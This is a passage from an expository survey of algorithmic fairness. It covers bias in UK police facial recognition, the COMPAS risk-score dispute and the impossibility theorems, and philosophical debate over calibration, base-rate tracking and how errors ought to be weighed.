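| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

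At a threshold of 0.8, the false match rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men, a large difference that is not visible in the figure for Black people as a whole. The rate also differed by age, at 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those aged 42 or over.

Whether a lower threshold makes the software more biased depends on whether one compares the groups' rates by difference or by ratio. When the threshold drops from 0.8 to 0.7, the gap between Black and white people widens from about 5 percentage points to about 39, but the ratio between their rates falls from well over 100 to about 4. The larger ratio is unreliable because the white rate at 0.8 is only 0.04%, with a standard error of the same size, but the ratio clearly falls.

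At 0.9 the false matches disappeared, but the software found the right person in 98% of searches for Asian people, 91% for white people and 87% for Black people. It is unclear whom this difference disadvantages, because a missed match may spare a suspect an investigation but may also leave a victim's case unsolved.

The laboratory calls a system equitable if its performance does not vary between groups, if the variation is not statistically significant, or if the variation is inconsequential for the people affected in actual use. The second condition is weaker than it sounds because it depends on the size of the test. At a setting of 0.85, Black women had a false match rate of 1.2% and white people had none, but the laboratory judged the variation too small to be statistically significant. A larger test of the same software might have shown statistically significant variation.

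The third condition requires knowing who suffers from an error. In these searches it is usually someone whose photograph is in the database and who could become a suspect, not the person in the image, who has no photograph there. The false candidate usually belongs to the same demographic group as the person in the image, so who is harmed also depends on whom the police search for. With equal numbers of searches for each group at a threshold of 0.7, Black women made up 37% of the top false candidates. When the laboratory reweighted the searches to match arrest figures, their share fell to 9%. The laboratory concluded that the mix of searches can affect equitability more than the algorithm's own bias does. But Black women accounted for about 1% of those arrests, so they were still overrepresented among the false candidates. White men accounted for 69% of arrests and 29% of the false candidates.

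Police chiefs had known about the bias for more than a year before the results became public. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey, 2025) reports that the National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold for a match after a warning in September 2024. The higher threshold greatly reduced the bias, but it also cut the share of searches that produced a potential match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month.

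That fall does not show how many criminals police would have missed at the higher threshold, because some of the lost matches were presumably false. The laboratory's figures do not show this either, because its pictures were generally of good quality and police often have worse ones. The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police used, but the Home Office says the software finds over 99% of true matches at that setting. In the laboratory's tests, that rate corresponds to a threshold of roughly 0.8 or lower, where the differences in false matches are substantial.

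The Home Office argues that a trained operator and an investigating officer check every potential match, and that police treat a match as intelligence rather than evidence. By November 2025, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, although nobody knows how many people officers had questioned by mistake. The APCC, which represents the elected commissioners who oversee police forces, still concluded that police had used the technology without adequate safeguards.

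The findings apply to one version of Cognitec's software. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* (2025) notes that this version dates from 2020 and that Cognitec has updated it several times since. The laboratory also tested a replacement from another company, Idemia. A second Home Office *Summary* (2025) reports that the replacement can run with high accuracy at settings where performance does not vary significantly between groups. Police using the old software had to give up leads to reduce bias, but with better software they can give up fewer.

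### Using one bias to offset another

Danks and London suggest that developers who cannot remove a bias can sometimes offset it with another. If they know how their data differ from the population, they can process the data with an equal bias in the opposite direction.

The university's questionnaire is a simple case. Suppose that 200 of its 1,000 students regularly visit the counselling service and 800 do not. Of the visitors, 60% need support, compared with 10% of the others, so 200 students, or 20%, need it overall. The questionnaire reaches 100 visitors and only 40 of the others. If the answers from each group match these percentages, 64 of the 140 replies, or 46%, report a need. To correct this, the university can count each visitor's answer twice and each of the other answers 20 times. This gives 120 + 80 = 200 out of 1,000, which is the correct 20%.

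The university now gives some students' answers ten times the weight of others', but these biased weights offset the bias in the sample, so the estimate is unbiased. However, a single unusual answer from a student who does not visit the service changes the estimate by two percentage points. The method also requires the university to know how many students visit the service, and the 40 non-visitors who replied have to resemble the 760 who did not. If those 40 were unusually keen to ask for help, the weights would magnify the error.

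People can also compensate for a bias that remains in the software. Danks and London say that a user who knows an algorithm relies on the wrong kind of information might decline to act on its output alone. Police officers who check face matches are supposed to do something similar. This correction is less exact than a numerical weight, because an officer can't measure how much more to doubt a match for a Black woman than one for a white man. The software also selects faces that look alike, so an officer may find the same pairs hard to tell apart.

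Correcting a measured disparity can leave the underlying bias in place. Researchers have tried to remove stereotypes from word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent how words relate to one another. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites work showing that these methods mostly hide the bias. The stereotyped associations can remain available to any program that uses the embeddings.

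### Whether only the data can be biased

In June 2020, people on Twitter shared an image from a program that sharpens blurred photographs. The program had turned a blurred but recognizable Barack Obama into a white man. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, replied that machine learning systems are biased when their data are biased. He added that the same program trained on photographs from Senegal would make everyone look African. His comments led to a bitter argument with Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team.

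Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, argues that algorithms themselves can be biased. The dispute is partly about what "algorithm" means. It makes little sense to call an algorithm discriminatory if the word means only a piece of mathematics, but an entire system in use, such as police face recognition, can obviously be biased. Stinson uses a meaning in between, a set of rules for a specific task, and holds that the same rules can be harmless for one task and discriminatory for another.

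Sorting people alphabetically can introduce bias. In 2020, Toronto-area school boards assigned children to online classes by surname, and then took longer than expected to hire teachers. Children whose names began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited an extra two weeks for lessons. The list of names contained no errors to correct, but a different rule, such as random order, would have avoided the ethnic pattern. Such a pattern is not always harmful. Stinson once supervised an exam in a hall for students at the end of the alphabet, where all but one of about 80 were Asian, but the sorting did them no harm because they had the same desks and lighting as everyone else.

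Learning algorithms also have rules that can introduce bias. This matters because a supporter of LeCun could object that nothing in this example learned from data. One of the most common learning algorithms, k-means, sorts points into a chosen number of clusters by minimizing the total squared distance between the points and the centres of their clusters. Suppose planners use it to place two clinics along a road. Fifty people live at kilometre 0, fifty at kilometre 10 and five at kilometre 30. The method puts one clinic at kilometre 0 and the other just short of kilometre 12, which leaves the five people at kilometre 30 about 18 kilometres from the nearest clinic. If the planners minimized the longest journey instead, the clinics would be at kilometres 5 and 30, and nobody would travel more than 5 kilometres. Both plans use the same complete and correct addresses, so the difference comes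 from the objective. Stinson cites researchers who similarly altered the objective of k-means so that a small, distant group got its own centre.

A program's rule for choosing its output can also exaggerate an imbalance in the data. If 60% of the faces consistent with a blurred image are white, a program that always returns the most likely type of face will return a white face every time. LeCun's version, trained on photographs from Senegal, would have the opposite bias. Even a fairly mixed collection of photographs would not be enough to remove the bias.

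In other systems the algorithm produces the biased data. Many recommendation services suggest films that similar users have liked. A new film has no ratings, so the service does not recommend it, and it has little chance to earn any. The service does recommend popular films, which then gain more ratings. An engineer who later examined the records would find a bias that the recommendation rule had helped create.

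Stinson's main example is the grading of British school-leavers in 2020. A-levels, the exams that decide many university places, had been cancelled because of Covid-19. Teachers tend to be slightly more generous than examiners, so officials used an algorithm to bring grades into line with earlier years. It kept each school's grades close to its past results. If no student at a school had ever received an A*, the highest grade, nobody there could get one. If a certain percentage of a school's students usually failed, the same percentage at the bottom of the class would fail again, regardless of their own work. Grades rose on average for students at private schools and fell for those at state schools in poor areas. Some students dropped from an A* to a C and lost places at elite universities.

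Stinson does not blame the data, which included every school's results and were arguably less biased than teachers' grades. Using a school's history to forecast its overall results was also reasonable. If five in every hundred students at a school usually fail, five is a good guess for next year. The mistake was using that forecast to fail five particular students, because a grade is supposed to reflect what each student has achieved. The algorithm did well at reproducing earlier results but not at judging individual achievement.

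Missing data was a real problem, since there were no exam papers from 2020, but officials still had to choose a rule for the records they had. A rule that let a student's own work outweigh the school's history would have given different grades from the same records, which shows that bias can come from the choice of rule as well as from the data.

A bias can have more than one source. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a common case in which a training set contains few members of a minority and the algorithm treats all errors alike. Training then favors accuracy on the majority. Developers could collect more examples from the minority or give more weight to errors about its members. Since either change would help, there is little point in arguing over whether the bias is in the data or the algorithm. The choice between the two changes depends on which is cheaper and which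 works better.

Stinson distinguishes where a bias lies from who is responsible for it. A fault in a dataset does not mean that the people who collected it were careless, and it does not excuse the people who wrote the algorithm. Developers usually choose which data to train on, so they can be at fault even when LeCun is right that the bias comes from the data.

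## Why one system cannot meet every statistical standard

Better data and a well-chosen target can remove many biases, but they cannot make a system meet every statistical standard at once. Researchers worked out why while arguing about COMPAS, the tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS turns a defendant's answers to a questionnaire into a score from 1 to 10, without using the defendant's race. ProPublica examined scores from Broward County, Florida, which mainly uses them to decide whom to release before trial. It counted people as reoffending if police arrested them for a new crime within two years, and treated any score of 5 or more as a flag. The counts below come from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*.

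| Prediction and outcome | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Cleared, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Cleared, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated 45% of Black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23% of white defendants (349 of 1,488) as higher risk. Among those who reoffended, it rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk. ProPublica called the tool biased because its errors tended to overstate the risk posed by Black defendants and understate the risk posed by white defendants.

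Northpointe, the developer, replied that COMPAS satisfies predictive parity. In the table, 63% of flagged Black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants reoffended, so a flag indicated a similar likelihood of reoffending for both groups. In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp defended the tool on the related ground that its scores are calibrated.

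Both sides had a reasonable idea of fairness. The score's defenders wanted it to mean the same thing for each group. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) points out that otherwise a judge would have a reason to treat people with the same score differently because of their race. ProPublica wanted equal error rates, since a Black defendant who stays out of trouble does not deserve a higher chance of a bad score than a white defendant who does the same.

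The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines the false positive rate with the wrong denominator, using everyone predicted to have the trait instead of everyone who lacks it. Calculated that way, COMPAS's rate is 37% for Black defendants and 41% for white defendants, and the disparity ProPublica reported disappears.

ProPublica's finding does not depend on its choice of cut-off. Critics thought the cut-off too low and proposed flagging only scores above 7, but *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) found that a large gap in error rates remains at that cut-off too. ProPublica did make a data-processing mistake. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) calculated that this mistake raised the overall reoffending rate in the data from 36% to 45%. The mistake changes the predictive values but hardly affects the false positive and false negative rates.

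A more serious problem is that the data record arrests, and many offenders are never caught. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes. If police catch reoffenders more often in one group than the other, every rate in the dispute could be misleading.

### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova traced the conflict to a formula that links the measures. In the formula, p is a group's base rate. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who have the trait, and predictive parity means equal PPV across groups. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of people with the trait whom the system flags, which equals 1 minus the false negative rate.

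In a group of N people, pN have the trait, and the system correctly flags TPR × pN of them. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. If PPV is 75%, for example, there is one wrong flag for every three correct ones. Multiplying these two quantities gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing by the (1 − p)N people who lack the trait gives the false positive rate:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

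Suppose groups C and D have 1,000 people each, with base rates of 50% and 20%. In both groups, 75% of the people the system flags have the trait (PPV), and the system flags 60% of the people who have it (TPR). In C, the system finds 300 of the 500 people with the trait. Since these are 75% of the people it flags, it flags 400 in total, 100 of them wrongly, which is 20% of the 500 people without the trait. In D, it finds 120 of the 200 people with the trait. It flags 160 in total, 40 of them wrongly, which is 5% of the 800 people without the trait.

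So someone in C who lacks the trait is four times as likely to be wrongly flagged as someone in D who lacks it, although the system is equally good at finding people with the trait in both groups and its flags are equally reliable. The factor of four comes entirely from p/(1 − p), which is 1 in C and 0.25 in D.

In ProPublica's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so flags that were equally reliable for both groups had to produce different error rates. The formula does not determine the size of the difference. If the flags had been equally reliable and COMPAS had flagged the same share of reoffenders in each group, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have been about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. It was actually 1.9 times the white rate, because COMPAS flagged 72% of Black reoffenders and only 52% of white ones.

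### The exceptions and the theorem about scores

The conflict disappears if base rates are equal or if the system predicts perfectly. The formula also allows a less familiar exception, in which the system misses some people but never flags anyone wrongly. For example, it could find 300 of the 500 people with the trait in C and 120 of the 200 in D, with no false positives. It would then satisfy both predictive parity and equalized odds, but it would miss 40% of the people with the trait in each group.

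Kleinberg and colleagues proved a separate theorem about risk scores rather than yes-or-no flags. It covers calibration within groups and two conditions they call balance. The average score of people with the trait must be the same in each group, and the average score of people without the trait must also be the same in each group.

A short calculation shows why these conditions conflict. If scores are calibrated, the average score in a group equals its base rate, p. If x is the average score of people with the trait and y is the average score of people without it, then px + (1 − p)y = p, which rearranges to y = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − x). If x is the same in two groups with different base rates, y must differ unless prediction is perfect, with x equal to 1 and y equal to 0. The bank's loan model, for instance, is calibrated, but applicants who repaid had an average score of 0.15 in group A and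 0.30 in group B.

The theorem has only two exceptions, equal base rates and perfect prediction. The cautious system that never flags anyone wrongly is not an exception, because calibration also applies to the people it clears. Among those people, 29% in group C and 9% in group D have the trait, so a single score cannot be accurate for both groups, and separate scores would violate the balance conditions. The theorem applies to any method of scoring, so a court could not avoid it by replacing COMPAS with judges' own estimates.

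### What designers can give up

When the measures conflict, designers have to accept an inequality somewhere. One option Chouldechova describes is to equalize false positive rates and predictive values and let the system miss more people in one group. To lower the false positive rate in C to 5% while keeping PPV at 75%, designers would have to cut TPR there from 60% to 15%, and the system would miss 425 of the 500 people with the trait. They could not raise the false positive rate in D to 20% instead, because TPR would have to be 240%. Chouldechova estimates that equalizing false positive rates in this way would make COMPAS miss around 70% of Black reoffenders.

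Designers can also leave the false positive rates unequal, as in the original example, or equalize both error rates and let the predictive values differ. If the system wrongly flagged 20% of people without the trait in D, as it does in C, it would make 160 wrong flags and 120 correct ones. A flag would then be right 43% of the time in D and 75% of the time in C.

Chouldechova suggests that unequal predictive values may sometimes be the best choice, and that one way to get them is to use a different cut-off for each group. A court that did this would treat defendants with the same score differently because of their race.

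Statistical parity, which requires a system to flag the same share of each group, can also conflict with equalized odds, which requires the same true positive and false positive rates in each group. Suppose 50% of group C and 20% of group D have the trait a system is meant to detect. If the system flags 60% of people with the trait and 20% of people without it in both groups, it meets equalized odds. But it flags 40% of C and only 28% of D, because more people in C have the trait. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) examines how the two measures relate. *Maximal Fairness* (2023) considers seven common measures and concludes that at most three can hold together.

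### Attempts to reconcile the measures

*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) proposes applying calibration to a system's scores and equal error rates to the decisions based on them. Both standards can then be met even when base rates differ. In the version of the example with equal error rates, suppose people in C get a score of 0.75 if the system flags them and 0.33 if it clears them, while people in D get 0.43 or 0.11. These scores are calibrated, and a single cut-off of 0.4 produces the same flags as before in both groups.

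This system still fails predictive parity. It correctly flags the same 120 people in D as the original system, but it wrongly flags 160 others instead of 40. Equalizing the error rates therefore leaves people in D who lack the trait worse off, without helping anyone in C.

Another response is to accept approximate equality. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Possibility of Fairness* that practitioners rarely need exact equality. They allowed false positive rates, false negative rates and predictive values to each differ between groups by up to five percentage points, and found many possible combinations of rates when base rates differed by less than 20 points. This is compatible with the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues, who showed that the data must come closer to one of the two exceptions as the permitted differences shrink towards zero.

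The kind of relaxation matters too. *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) keeps calibration and requires only that a weighted sum of the error rates match across groups, but still finds the combination problematic.

Bell and colleagues also looked for acceptable selections in five real datasets. In New York employment data, they found some for every number of people selected, whether they compared sexes or races. They found none for a Ukrainian school exam in German, where the rates for rural and urban students differed by 18 points. They also found none for boys and girls on the Ukrainian language exam, where the difference was only six points but the outcome was rare. The researchers already knew people's outcomes when they made these selections, so finding an acceptable one shows only that it exists. Building a model that can produce one in advance is much harder.

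A small tolerance can also hide a large change in results. Suppose COMPAS had flagged 1,411 Black defendants instead of 2,174, and 903 of those flagged had reoffended. All three measures would then have been within five points of the figures for white defendants, but the tool would have missed 998 Black reoffenders instead of 532. A five-point tolerance is also large when rates are low, since it would allow false positive rates of 1% in one group and 6% in another.

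Beigang (2023), in *Causal models and algorithmic fairness*, proposes matching each person in one group with a similar person in the other, then applying equalized odds and predictive parity to the matched groups. If the matching covers everything relevant to the outcome, the matched groups should have the same base rate, which is one of the exceptions to the theorem. Beigang argues that these modified versions of the two standards no longer conflict.

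In *Effects of Matching on Evaluation of Accuracy, Fairness, and Fairness Impossibility*, Honenberger, Ola and colleagues (2024) used COMPAS data to pair Black and white defendants with the same sex, age, number of prior convictions and charge. The gap in false positive rates fell from 22 percentage points to 8, and the gap in predictive values fell from 5 to 3, but COMPAS still wrongly flagged Black defendants more often. The matched sample was also unusual, since about half of it had no prior convictions, compared with 29% of the full dataset, and some records appeared up to seven times.

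Matching people with similar records seems useful for checking whether a tool treats them differently. It cannot replace comparing whole groups, because it removes any disparity that comes from the records themselves. A critic who thinks police arrest Black people too readily would want to include differences in records when looking for bias.

### What the theorems leave open

Some researchers have described these results as the impossibility of fairness. Green and Hu (2018), in *The Myth in the Methodology*, object that only a particular set of statistics is impossible to satisfy together, and that calling this a limit on fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory". Fairness may not require all of these measures, and it may require things that none of them captures. COMPAS misclassified 36% of Black defendants and 33% of white ones. Someone whom a court wrongly detained could object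 to the detention even if the two rates were identical. A defendant could also object to a sentence based on predicted crimes, however evenly the predictions were distributed.

Green and Hu are right that the mathematics does not rule out fair decisions, but anyone who thought fairness required every one of these measures now has to give one up. They also warn against concluding that every choice is equally good because none satisfies everyone. In their view, the theorems show that there are no easy answers, but there may still be right ones.

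Green (2021) argues for looking beyond the decision procedure and asking whether an algorithm can promote justice in practice. This does not make the rates compatible, but it can reduce the harm that unequal rates cause. Chouldechova shows that if flagged defendants get longer sentences, the difference between groups in average sentence among people who do not reoffend equals the extra time multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With ProPublica's figures and an extra ten months, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about two months more on average than white ones. If the extra time were one month instead, the difference would be about six days. If the court used the same scores to offer help, being wrongly flagged might even benefit a defendant.

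The theorems force a choice among measures whenever base rates differ and predictions are imperfect, but Kleinberg and colleagues do not recommend one. One person might choose the same measure everywhere, as Hedden does in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, which argues that fairness requires only calibration within groups. Another might hold lenders to calibration and courts to equal error rates. Both accept the theorems and leave some measure unmet in each case. They disagree about whether the reasons for preferring a measure change with the purpose of the decision, which no calculation about error rates can settle.

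## The case for one standard in every setting

Philosophers who want to judge every system by one standard disagree about which standard to use. Some want predictions to be equally trustworthy for every group. Others want the people who run a system to treat an error as equally serious no matter who suffers it. Still others want a ban on treating anyone worse because of traits such as race or sex. Supporters of each standard apply it to courts, banks and hospitals, though they expect the resulting decisions to differ between settings.

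### People, coins and rooms

Hedden's *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* gives the best-known argument for equally trustworthy predictions. Hedden describes a plainly fair system and checks which measures it fails. If a fair system can fail a measure, fairness does not require passing that measure.

Everyone in the example receives a coin at random. The coins have different biases, and each is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. A second random draw assigns each person to room A or room B. The predictor uses the number on a person's coin as their risk score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. It doesn't use the room assignments, and no other method can be expected to predict more accurately. It still makes mistakes, because a coin with a 75% chance of heads lands tails a quarter of the time.

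Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels indicate, 10 people in each room get heads.

| Measure | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
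| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Share of heads predictions that are right | 75% | 60% |
| Share of tails predictions that are right | 87.5% | 60% |
| False positive rate divided by false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
| Overall error rate | 20% | 40% |
| Share of people predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |
| Heads predictions divided by actual heads | 1.2 | 1 |

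Hedden considers eleven proposed measures of fairness, and ten of them differ between the rooms. The predictor always meets the eleventh, calibration within groups, because a score of 0.75 means a 75% chance of heads in either room. Nobody suffers an injustice by being in room B, so Hedden concludes that fairness requires none of the ten.

Base rates are equal in this example, so the impossibility theorems do not explain the failures. Equal base rates make it possible to satisfy all the measures together but do not guarantee it. The predictor makes twice as many mistakes in room B because all the coins there are close to 50-50, while most coins in room A are clear cases.

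This argument rules out the alternatives to calibration but gives no reason to want calibration itself. Hedden's reason is the one defenders of COMPAS gave, that a score should mean the same thing for every group. Hedden says only that calibration is "perhaps" necessary, and suspects that fairness may require slightly less. A tool that gives a score of 0.7 to people whose real chance is 60% is inaccurate, but it is even-handed if it does so in every group.

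Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, doubts that a lack of calibration entails unfair bias. People do not think it does in ordinary hiring, and Lippert-Rasmussen finds it hard to see why algorithms should be different. Suppose that, among the applicants a manager rates as promising, those from one college succeed more often than those from another. Most people would say the manager judges the second college's graduates badly, but few would call this an injustice. They might react differently if the groups were ethnic, but then their objection would depend on which groups the manager misjudged.

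### Base-rate tracking

In 2022 the philosopher Benjamin Eva proposed base-rate tracking, which requires differences between groups' average risk scores to match the differences between their base rates. A calibrated model meets this requirement because its average score in each group equals the group's base rate. Stewart, Eva and colleagues prove in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (2024) that base-rate tracking is strictly weaker than calibration, and that it still conflicts with equalized odds in all but trivial cases.

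In Eva's example, an algorithm uses credit records to score drivers' accident risk, giving 5% to those with good credit and 10% to those with bad credit. There are as many young drivers as old, and half of each group has good credit. Among the young, 3.75% have accidents whether their credit is good or bad. Among the old, 2.5% of those with good credit have accidents, as do 5% of those with bad credit. The algorithm is not calibrated by age, because young drivers who score 5% have accidents more often than old drivers with the same score. But it meets Eva's rule, because both age groups have an average score of 7.5% and an accident rate of 3.75%. Eva considers the algorithm fair to both groups because its errors offset each other.

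Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, replies that this is little consolation to an old driver with good credit, who gets the same score as a riskier young driver, even if old drivers with bad credit get scores below their actual risk. The algorithm also gives young drivers different scores because of a credit record that has nothing to do with their driving. Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, has since related base-rate tracking to individual fairness, the idea that similar people should get similar predictions. The driver example shows how much the two ideas can differ, since two young drivers with the same risk get scores of 5% and 10%.

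*Reevaluating COMPAS* applies base-rate tracking to the tool that ProPublica criticized. The test has to use scores instead of flags, because a cut-off can exaggerate differences between scores. The bank's loan model, for example, flagged 20% of one group and 60% of the other, although their average scores were only 20 points apart, the same gap as in their default rates. In ProPublica's data, COMPAS flagged 59% of Black defendants and 35% of white ones, a gap of 24 percentage points, while their reoffending rates were only 12 points apart. The cut-off could account for that difference, so the flags alone don't show that COMPAS fails the test.

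### Crude scores that pass the test

A lender can satisfy calibration while ignoring nearly everything that distinguishes one applicant from another. Suppose two neighbourhoods, North and South, have 1,000 loan applicants each. Group A makes up 80% of applicants in North and 20% in South, and the rest belong to group B. Applicants with sound credit records default 10% of the time, and those with poor records default 50% of the time. Three quarters of each group have sound records in North, and half do in South. The default rate for both groups is therefore 20% in North and 30% in South.

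One bank gives everyone in North a score of 0.2 and everyone in South a score of 0.3. A second bank scores each applicant 0.1 or 0.5 based on their credit record. Both banks' scores are calibrated within groups, and both banks refuse anyone who scores above 0.25.

| Result | Scores by neighbourhood | Scores by credit record |
|---|---|---|
| Loans made | 1,000 | 1,250 |
| Defaults | 200 | 125 |
| Refused, group A | 20% | 30% |
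| Refused, group B | 80% | 45% |

The first bank turns away 400 members of group B with sound records and loses money by doing so. American lenders once refused whole neighbourhoods in a similar way, a practice known as redlining. A bank that wanted to exclude group B could deliberately choose the crude model and truthfully report that its scores were calibrated.

Supporters of calibration can accept all of this, because they do not think calibration is enough for fairness. Hedden suggests that fairness may also require a model to ignore group membership and anything that stands in for it, as neighbourhood does here. Long (2020) observes in *Fairness in machine learning* that people can object to a calibrated procedure if it exposes them to more risk of error than necessary, or if someone chose it to make them worse off. The first bank would fail a requirement of reasonable accuracy. But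 accuracy costs money and often reduces privacy, so supporters of that requirement would still have to say how much accuracy a lender owes an applicant, and whether a court owes a defendant more.

### Whether a calibrated score means the same for everyone

Hu disputes the most common argument for calibration, that it makes a score mean the same thing whoever receives it. Hu objects that everyone belongs to many groups at once. In Hu's example, everyone has a risk score of 8, and there are eight groups of equal size. The table shows the share of each group that has the predicted outcome.

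| Group | Aged 35 | Aged 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Black men | 80% | 100% |
| Black women | 80% | 60% |
| White men | 100% | 90% |
| White women | 60% | 70% |

The share is 80% for Black people, for white people, and for each age group, but it is 92.5% for men and 67.5% for women. Emily is a white woman aged 20. Her chance is 80% if we go by her race or her age, 67.5% if we go by her sex, and 70% if we use all three. Calibration by race does not show which figure is right for her. Philosophers have argued about this problem, called the reference class problem, since the nineteenth century.

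Checking more groups helps only up to a point. Unless a tool is perfect, someone can always define a group of the people it gets wrong, and the tool will not be calibrated for that group. Hu adds that if a court could work out the right reference class for every defendant, it would not need calibration as reassurance, since it could look up each person's risk directly. Hedden's coins avoid the difficulty because each is labeled with the one correct probability for its owner.

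Hu disputes the reply that calibration protects people as members of particular groups, whatever it implies about individuals. On Hu's account, a judge who acts on a score alone is not treating anyone as a Black person in particular, or as a 35-year-old. We cannot tell from statistics about scores which of a person's groups, if any, explains the treatment. Emily would also take little comfort in knowing that the average white person's score is as reliable as the average Black person's.

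*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) defends calibration because miscalibrated scores give decision-makers an incentive to treat groups differently, a reason Kleinberg and colleagues also raised. This reason does not depend on what a score means. The paper measures miscalibration at a given score by subtracting one group's rate of the outcome from the other's. In Hu's table, the difference is 0 points for race and 25 for sex, so a judge who wanted accurate predictions would have reason to be harsher with men who scored 8 than with women who did, but no similar reason to distinguish by race.

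This argument seems to survive Hu's objection, and it suggests checking the groups that decision-makers can recognize but should not base decisions on. But it works only for someone who already believes that judges should not act on race, so the case for calibration rests partly on the ban on worse treatment.

### Whether rooms can stand for races

Hedden's example may also not apply to groups that matter in society. Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) point out in *People are not coins* that anyone can toss a coin repeatedly to learn its bias, but a court cannot release the same defendant a thousand times. Developers of a tool like COMPAS have to use other people's records. The paper compares setting a driver's insurance premium from that driver's own history with setting it from accidents among people of similar age and sex, which makes a careful driver pay for other people's accidents.

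Viganò and colleagues regard predictions of this second kind as *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that there is a moral reason against them, but stronger reasons can outweigh it. For example, a doctor in an emergency may use statistics about other patients to save a life. They suggest that such predictions might be fair only if errors harm different groups proportionately, and that equalized odds could be the right test of proportionality. Hedden's coin example cannot rule this out, because reading a coin's label requires no information about anyone else.

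Hedden's second version of the example weakens this reply. In it, real borrowers are assigned to two rooms by lot. Any model that predicts defaults well may have different error rates in the two rooms, even if its developers trained it entirely on other people's records, but nobody has a complaint about which room they are in. The source of the data therefore does not explain why unequal error rates would be unfair. If they are unfair between races but not between rooms, something about race must explain the difference.

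Hedden agrees that the rooms are unlike races, since nobody has oppressed people for being in room B and the room has no effect on how a coin lands. But a single fair system that fails a measure is enough to show that fairness does not always require that measure. That is correct, but it leaves open a more limited rule, such as equal error rates between groups that a society has mistreated. That rule could apply everywhere, so it would also be a fixed standard, though its results would depend on each society's history.

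### Weighing errors alike

Long starts from the harm that errors cause. Anyone who acts on predictions exposes people to the risk of a wrong decision, and fairness requires giving each person's interests their proper weight. Those weights determine the threshold, the level of risk at which the decision-maker should act.

Let *C* be the harm of acting when one should not and *M* the harm of failing to act when one should. If a person has probability *p* of having the predicted trait, acting carries an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *C*, and not acting carries *p* × *M*. Acting is better when the first is smaller than the second, which happens when

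*p* > *C*/(*C* + *M*)

Suppose a court believes that wrongly jailing a defendant before trial is four times as bad as wrongly releasing someone who then misses the hearing. It should detain only people with more than a 4/(4 + 1) = 80% chance of missing it. The court can also offer defendants a free ride to the hearing. A wasted ride does little harm, so suppose failing to offer a needed ride is four times as bad as offering an unneeded one. The threshold for offering a ride is 1/(1 + 4) = 20%. A defendant with a 50% chance of missing the hearing should therefore get the ride and stay out of jail. Both thresholds come from choosing the action with the lower expected harm, and the court applies that principle in the same way to everyone.

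Long uses this principle to defend calibration. Suppose a score of 8 means an 80% risk for white defendants and a 60% risk for Black ones, and a court that does not know this detains everyone who scores 8 or more. A Black defendant with a score of 8 then has a 40% chance of being detained needlessly, twice the white defendant's 20%. By the formula, a court that sets its threshold at 80% treats needless detention as four times as bad as mistaken release, while one that sets it at 60% treats it as only one and a half times as bad. The court is therefore giving less weight to harm to Black defendants, although nobody intends it.

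In Long's view, unequal false positive rates do not by themselves show unfair treatment. Suppose a teacher grades two sections of a course, and 80% of the Bs are correct in each. The first section has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, and the second has the reverse. The teacher gives 10 Bs in the first section, 2 of them by mistake, and 20 in the second, 4 of them by mistake. The false positive rate, meaning the share of students who deserve an A but get a B, is therefore 10% in the first section and 40% in the second. A student in the second section who wrongly gets a B can complain about the mistake, but the teacher would have graded the same paper the same way in the first.

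The ratio of false positives to false negatives may seem a better sign of how someone weighs errors. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) argues that equal predictive accuracy concerns what one ought to believe, while the balance between errors concerns what to do. Hellman treats a difference between groups in that balance as a sign of possible unfairness, without claiming that it is unfair in itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Babic and Johnson King (2025) also hold that decision-makers should care equally about each group and that unequal ratios are *prima facie* evidence that they do not.

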